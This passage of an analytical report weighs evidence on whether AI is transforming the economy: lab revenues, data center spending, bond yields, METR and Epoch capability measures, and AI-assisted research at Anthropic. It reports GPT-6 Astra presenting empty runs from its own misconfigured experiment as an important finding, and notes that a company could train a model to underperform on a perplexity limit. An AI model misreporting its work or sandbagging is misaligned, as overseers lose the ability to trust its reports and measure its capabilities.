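| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.5 billion | About $4.9 billion |
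| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

(Anthropic's first quarter is its first-half revenue minus its second-quarter revenue. OpenAI's first two figures follow from the growth rates Dina reports.)

Combined revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, but the quarterly growth rate has not kept rising, as it would if growth were accelerating. The rate averaged a little under 50% in the two quarters to early 2026, rose to 75% in the second quarter and fell to 48% in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's growth fell from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters.

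Run rates grew in a similar burst. InterCapital puts Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of September and still at that level in November, nearly 20% short of its internal target for the quarter, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026). The two companies' latest run rates total about $131 billion, more than four times the December 2025 figure, even though that total excludes xAI.

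Much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from existing customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. In the surveys of workers, by contrast, most of the increase in AI-assisted hours came from new users. Agents could explain the difference, because they can run up large bills without taking more of anyone's working time.

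Customers are paying a great deal for AI, and far more than a year ago. This is better evidence of usefulness than user counts are. But companies can overspend on a new tool before they know what it is worth, and revenue from usage fees can fall as quickly as it rose.

Profits are harder to interpret. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, spending about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million, after counting $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's valuation.

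### When would AI revenue reach 10% of GDP?

Suppose American GDP is $33 trillion and grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. Starting from $131 billion at the end of October 2026, AI revenue would reach a share *s* of GDP after

*t* = ln(*s* × 33,000 / 131) / (ln *m* − ln 1.05) years,

where *m* is the factor by which revenue multiplies each year. The last row of the table uses a growth rate that halves every year instead of a constant one.

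| Growth in revenue | Reaches 1% of GDP | Reaches 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, roughly the recent pace | June 2027 | November 2028 |
| Threefold a year | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| Doubling each year | April 2028 | November 2031 |
| 50% a year | June 2029 | November 2035 |
| 200%, then 100%, 50%, 25% and so on | September 2027 | Never; peaks at about 4% |

AI revenue reaches 1% of GDP before the end of the decade in every row, so reaching that level would be little help in telling which future is coming. Reaching 10% would be more informative, but the date depends almost entirely on how quickly growth slows. The first and last rows reach 1% only a few months apart, yet one reaches 10% in 2028 and the other never does.

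Revenue of 10% of GDP would be $3.3 trillion at today's prices, about a fifth of what American employers spend on pay and benefits. Companies could afford that only if AI replaced a lot of labor or let them produce much more. This comparison only shows scale, because the revenue comes from the whole world and much of it goes to suppliers of chips and power. If prices kept falling, usage would have to grow faster than revenue. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter growth by about $600 million.

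Investors appear to expect slower growth than a simple extrapolation would suggest. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and gross margins of 40–50% to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. Starting from revenue of $81 billion, that would take growth of roughly 50% a year. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, which implies somewhat faster growth, but still far less than fivefold every year.

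Quarterly revenue growth would be a stronger sign of a discontinuous transition if it kept rising for a year or more from an already large base and the new revenue came from many industries. Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 came largely from its coding tool, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Software is where the normal-technology view would expect AI to spread first.

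### The data center boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025. In early 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, while Microsoft was investing at a rate of about $150 billion a year. The total is roughly $650 billion, or 2% of American GDP, though some of it pays for warehouses and for data centers abroad.

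Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, which sells most of the AI chips, had $115.8 billion in revenue in its latest quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for about 93% of that. Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from the cloud companies' investment, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

The AI investment boom is large by historical standards but not unprecedented. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in 2025 that American railroad investment peaked at about 6% of GDP in the nineteenth century, and that telecom investment peaked at about 1% in the dot-com boom. AI investment has passed the telecom peak but would have to triple, to about $2 trillion a year, to match the railroad peak. Even that would not show that AI had stopped being a normal technology, since railroads were one. AI companies do have less time to earn their money back than railroads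 did, because track lasts for decades while AI chips become outdated within several years.

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases under long contracts, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $71 billion is due within a year of September 2026, and about half of the total by the end of 2030. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that some contracts require payment even if Anthropic does not use the capacity, whereas its customers can leave at any time. Commitments on this scale show that Anthropic's managers expect demand to keep growing, but they are not independent evidence that it will.

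Building data centers can raise GDP growth even if nobody ever uses them. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure does not subtract imports, and many of the chips and servers come from Asia. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, estimated that after subtracting imports, AI investment contributed close to zero to American growth in 2025.

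Investment adds to GDP growth only when it increases. If the four companies' spending rises from $400 billion to $650 billion, the extra $250 billion is worth about 0.8% of GDP. If 60% of it pays for imports, the contribution to growth is about 0.3 percentage points. If spending then stays at $650 billion, it contributes nothing to growth the following year. A surge in GDP during construction is therefore different from the lasting rise in productivity that AI might bring later.

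### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the demand for computing comes from companies that the sellers finance. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, even though no one outside the two companies has bought anything.

Amazon, for example, held a stake in Anthropic worth about $74 billion on paper in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years (Fortune, 2026). Amazon also profits on paper when Anthropic's valuation rises. Its second-quarter results included a $53.4 billion gain, mostly from this stake. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion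 of Anthropic's stock when it went public.

These deals make cloud revenue a poor measure of independent demand. Ehsan notes that it is hard to tell how much of the cloud business would exist without the investments. The deals also concentrate risk, since a supplier could lose its investment and its customer at the same time. This happened to telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel, which had lent their customers money to buy equipment before the dot-com crash. The deals could still be sensible, since Amazon may have good reason to think Anthropic will succeed, and Anthropic needs computing power before it can earn the money to pay for it.

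The AI labs' own sales are less vulnerable to this problem because most of the money comes from customers the labs do not fund. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion is about three times what its partners put into the stock offering and exceeds the $71 billion of commitments due in the first year. Supplier funding has probably let Anthropic grow faster, but it does not explain why other companies pay for its models.

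### What interest rates reveal about investors' expectations

Stock prices show how much investors expect particular companies to earn. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that bonds are a better guide to whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy. The Stanford lab's interest-rate indicator rests on the same idea, that people who expect to be richer save less. Chow and colleagues add that people who expect AI to kill them would also save less, so either belief should raise the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In its simplest form, the argument is

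*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

For example, suppose *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. Growth will normally be 2% a year, but investors see some chance that it will jump to 15% after five years. The model then gives these rates for a ten-year bond.

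| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 9.4% |

If investors were nearly certain that AI would depart from the pattern of a normal technology, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. But a 20% chance would add only one percentage point, which a change in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide. Interest rates are therefore more useful for ruling out a confident consensus among investors than for detecting a serious minority view.

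Chow and colleagues support the theory with data from inflation-linked bonds, which show higher long-term real rates where forecasters expect faster growth. They also cite research in which people who feared nuclear war saved less. When they first made the argument in early 2023, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. Anyone confident that it would come sooner could profit by borrowing at low rates or betting against long-term bonds. They would not have to wait for the AI to arrive, because bond prices would fall as soon as other investors changed their minds.

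One objection is that people might respond to transformative AI by saving more. A worker who expects AI to take over most jobs has a strong reason to buy assets while still earning a salary, which would push interest rates down. Uncertainty about the future can have the same effect. Investors may also be wrong, and those who disagree with them may not have enough money to move the government bond market.

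A study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this would mean that investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. The study could cover only a few releases, and other news also affected yields, but the result gives some reason to be cautious about treating each rise in rates as a sign of growing belief in AI.

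The ten-year American government bond had a nominal yield of more than 5% in early December 2026, according to CFi.CN. If investors expect inflation of 2.5% a year, the real yield is about 2.5%. That is higher than for most of the past two decades, but far below what it would be if investors confidently expected explosive growth. This is consistent with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's grade of mild evidence for a transformation. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates soon, which could explain some of the yield even if beliefs about AI had not changed.

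The data center boom may itself be raising interest rates by increasing demand for loans. If long-term real rates rose by several percentage points and borrowing and monetary policy could not explain the rise, that would be much stronger evidence that investors expect AI to bring either prosperity or catastrophe, though it would not show which.

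## Do capability tests show a break from trend, and do they predict real work?

Capability tests measure what AI can already do, unlike interest rates, which depend on what investors expect it to do. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, cover several years of models on a single scale, so researchers use them to judge whether progress has broken from its trend.

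### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The AI usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the four-step calculation.

1. METR pays people to do each task and times them. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task.
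2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools that let it write and run code. Software scores the results, and reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. It gives the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t* as *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is *h*, the time horizon.

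Suppose a model has an *h* of four hours and a *b* of 1. Its chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which for this model is one hour. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about this 80% figure than the 50% one.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every two-hour task.

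### A shorter doubling time

METR first reported in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the pace had picked up. The latest estimate comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

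| Period | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 6.5 times |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At the original pace, the horizon would have grown to only about seven hours. But the departure from trend looks smaller from a later starting point. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025, and Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026) calculated that, from there, the old trend would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

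METR introduced the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't in order to estimate the model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the old set, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was about 12 hours and probably between 5 and 66. METR came to consider any estimate above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

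The new tasks remove this ceiling, but measuring how long they take people is difficult because several experts would each have to spend days on a single task. When METR (2026) last enlarged the old set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Some of the human times for the new, longer tasks are also estimates. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, so it is weak evidence about a week of work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

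Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that plausible errors could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed doubling times by no more than 10%. With errors that large, the 27-hour reading could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

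The trend is less secure if METR's timing errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that they probably are. METR had only about three timings per task, mostly from people its staff knew, and it paid these people by the hour. When METR compared such contractors with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast. Such expertise may save a larger share of the time on long tasks. If a "one-hour" task takes an expert half an hour and an "eight-hour" task takes two hours, then a model that moves from one to the other has doubled its horizon twice, not three times. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis could not rule out a related bias, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

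In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found another irregularity in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked. This can't explain the recent growth, because the best models had already passed the easier range by March 2025. Progress on checkable software tasks has almost certainly sped up, even though nobody knows the current horizon to within a factor of two.

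### The Epoch Capabilities Index and a test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. Few models have taken every test, and no test suits both the weakest and the strongest models, so a simple average would be misleading. Epoch AI instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*ability* − *difficulty*)))

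Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one put the two on the same scale. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.1, a model rated 130 would score 12%, one rated 150 would score 50%, and one rated 170 would score 88%.

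A model's overall score hides differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Small gaps between scores also mean little. Lee put Fable 5.1's overall score at 164, two points below Astra's, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it stood at 166 by late October.

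In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming problems. Epoch compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to data from models released up to a given date, predicted the next six months, and recorded the error, then moved the date forward and repeated this. Curves that fit old data closely but have no predictive value do badly on this test.

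| Measure | Did progress accelerate? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | No; a single straight line predicted best |

Two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" (or "thinking") models, best described the three measures that accelerated. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, there was a one-time jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. This is a real but limited break, in which progress moves to a faster steady rate. Several curves that keep bending upward predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not rule out continued acceleration.

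WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. AI companies have not trained their models for such conditions, which may be why progress on this benchmark did not speed up. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

The index's top score rose by 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, then by a little more than 16 over the next 14 months. The index shows no sign of sustained acceleration among public models, though two intervals could easily hide a recent change. Models that companies have not released may also be improving faster. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study inside Anthropic found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate.

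### Mathematics in 2026

The biggest change came in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Less than five months later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

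Several of the year's results settled famous questions. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. Another, found with AI in November, proved the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's model also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes how the physicists OpenAI had appointed affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

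AI's output in mathematics clearly jumped, but its underlying ability may have risen more smoothly. Under the formula behind the ECI, if a model's ability rises in three equal steps, its chance of solving each of 4,000 equally hard problems can rise from 0.25% to 1.8%, then 12%, then 50%. The number of solutions would go from 10 to 72, then 477, then 2,000. Outsiders would see a sudden breakthrough, and its social effect could be abrupt, even though the model had improved steadily.

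Easily checked answers probably helped in two ways. During training, a computer can reward a model for each correct proof or answer, which gives the model far more practice than human graders could provide. After training, developers can attempt many problems and keep the successes. According to Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That success rate is excellent if software can find the good proofs, but it would be nearly useless if an expert had to spend a week on each attempt. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, so people still had a lot to check.

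Checking does not fully explain these results, because a computer can confirm a proof only after someone has found it, and trying random arguments would never produce a proof of hundreds of pages. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI's proof uses a completely new construction. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can have original ideas. But mathematicians had already chosen most of these problems and stated precisely what would count as a solution, and in other research those steps are often the hard part.

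### Work that is hard to check

METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

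The designs have nonetheless improved. A year earlier, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because there is no equivalent of a 50% success rate to track from year to year.

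The CRUX research program tests whether agents can do open-ended AI research, in which they have to decide what is worth pursuing. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that agents built on leading models wrote papers in these tests, and that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. It argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Rejection alone is weak evidence, because leading conferences also reject most papers by people, but "unambiguously" suggests that these papers were not close to acceptance. Kapoor and Narayanan have a stake in the outcome, but they plan to repeat the trials regularly with better models, which will show whether the papers are improving.

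In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article. Graders checked the results against the requirements Epoch would expect an employee to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

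A benchmark would miss some of the failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about what those models could do, and a manager who read only the report might have believed it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check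 their own work would not have fixed the problem.

The two leading models are roughly tied on the ECI, so the index did not predict the 17-point gap between them. One pair of models and one employer are not much evidence, but a test that predicted real work well should have given the two models different scores.

A score of 82% also does not mean AI can do 82% of the work. Suppose the work for a task is acceptable only if it meets ten requirements, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others.

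| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A person has to step in almost as often when a model scores 82% as when it scores 65%, but much less often at 99% than at 90%. This could explain why high benchmark scores have had modest economic effects. It also means that larger effects could arrive quickly once models improve a little more. Epoch has already seen this with one task, making basic charts. It dropped the task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

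### Will the gap close?

People who expect a fast transition reply that coding had the same gap until recently. METR found in earlier work that agents did much worse when people judged their code as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. People who make this argument expect judgment-heavy work to follow, and they think that treating the current gap as permanent repeats a mistake people made about programming.

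But programming may have been an unusually easy case. A translated program should behave like the original, so engineers can check it by running both, and developers can train models on millions of such checks. Nobody can check a choice of research topic that way, because the results may take years. The reply is still persuasive for work that people can grade reliably, such as making charts, but it is weaker when experts disagree about the quality of the work or have to wait for results.

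Data from inside AI companies give some idea of the gap between benchmark results and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared the length of real tasks that AI completes for employees with estimates based on benchmarks, both at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's internal figure was only about 12 minutes.

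Naam's calculation converts ECI scores into time horizons, so the benchmark figures in this comparison are not direct measurements. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfill. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. On the curve used earlier, with a *b* of 1, that would make the 80% horizon four times shorter without any difference in ability. Impossible requests could explain some of the gap, but probably not the full factor of 33.

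Even a 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons would not protect jobs for long if both grew at the same rate. The real-work horizon would reach today's benchmark horizon in 18 months, after about five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam argues that this won't happen, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026, but four months is too short to establish that. The most useful measure would be how long real work takes to catch up with each benchmark result. A steady delay of a year or two would favor a fast transition, while a growing delay would favor the normal-technology view.

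### Perplexity as a yardstick

The choice of capability measure could soon have practical consequences. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

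Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next,

perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is easy to compute, needs no human graders and changes smoothly as models improve. It also avoids running out of hard questions, although some uncertainty always remains because text is partly unpredictable.

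On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success.

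Epoch's test for acceleration supports the objection that perplexity misses too much. Progress sped up when companies began training models to reason and giving them more time to do so, which can greatly improve a model without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. Companies normally have a reason to make their models look better on tests, but a company under a perplexity limit could cheat by making its models look worse, for instance by training a model to assign slightly inaccurate probabilities while it still did its work just as well.

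## How much is AI speeding up AI research inside the companies?

Capability tests measure existing models. People who expect a discontinuous transition care more about how quickly companies can build the next ones, and how much of that speed comes from AI. Outsiders see little of this work, so most of the evidence is figures that companies chose to publish. The main exception is an investigation of Anthropic that METR finished in October 2026.

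### Staff, time and computing power

Among the metrics Chan and colleagues propose for AI research, surveys of high-stakes decisions and lists of permissions concern AI's authority. Four others help show how much of the research AI is doing.

| Metric | Change that would suggest automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Progress holds up or accelerates while headcount stays flat | Better methods, or more computing power per person |
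| Researchers' time | Hours move from writing code to choosing and checking work | Promotion of researchers into management |
| Division of computing power | More of it goes to running agents that do research | Wasteful use of agents |
| Capital's share of research spending | Computing takes a growing share and salaries a shrinking one | Larger training runs or more expensive chips |

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on researchers' salaries and $4 billion on computing, so capital's share of the total is 80%. If the lab replaces half its researchers with agents that cost $500 million to run, the share rises to 90%. But the share would also reach 90% if the lab kept all its researchers, automated none of their work, and raised its computing budget to $9 billion for bigger training runs.

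Headcount is ambiguous too. A growing staff does not rule out automation, because a company whose researchers become more productive may hire more of them. How researchers spend their time is less ambiguous. If they cut their programming from 20 hours a week to four and the lab still produces more code, AI is probably writing it. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, computing power and capital's share fairly easy for companies to track, while time use takes more effort.

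### Why AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. For example, suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI makes 80 hours of that work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 hours and the speedup is about 3.6x. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speedup would be only 5x.

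| Share of original time affected | AI does it 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.4x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 16.8x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

The share of code that AI writes differs from *f*. If researchers used to spend 40% of their time programming and AI now writes 80% of the code, AI affects only 32% of the original time. Making that part ten times faster makes the whole job only about 1.4 times faster, because researchers still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and interpret the results.

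The formula assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way. If AI makes code quick to write, a team might, for instance, test ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to test, and the formula would then understate the benefit. It would overstate the benefit if AI-written code took longer to review.

### Anthropic's internal data

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

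Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Most of that code must also be in addition to what engineers used to write. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, Claude can have replaced at most 100 lines of the engineer's own work. Some of the other 700 are useful but would not have been worth a person's time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done.

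A poll avoids part of this problem by asking about projects people would have done anyway. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk.

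People may also mean different things by "4x". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a strict definition, under which Anthropic would value AI as much as having its technical staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up tasks that originally took more than 75% of their working time. The post describes such a speedup as very unlikely. An employee who finishes four times as many pieces of code could honestly report 4x while falling far short of this definition.

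Anthropic's data on research judgment are more tentative. The company picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, such as pursuing the wrong explanation for a crashed training run. It gave various models the work up to that point and prompted them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

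Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result does not mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher went wrong at one decision in ten and chose well at the other nine, a model with these success rates would have the better idea about 24% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, though with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of almost nine points. Claude, as the judge, may also rate suggestions from other Claude models too favorably.

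Claude has improved much more at reaching a goal someone else has set. In one test, a model has to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating these multiples as real-world speedups, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

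Claude agents also did well on a research problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers working for about a week closed 23%. The agents designed their own experiments and used about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

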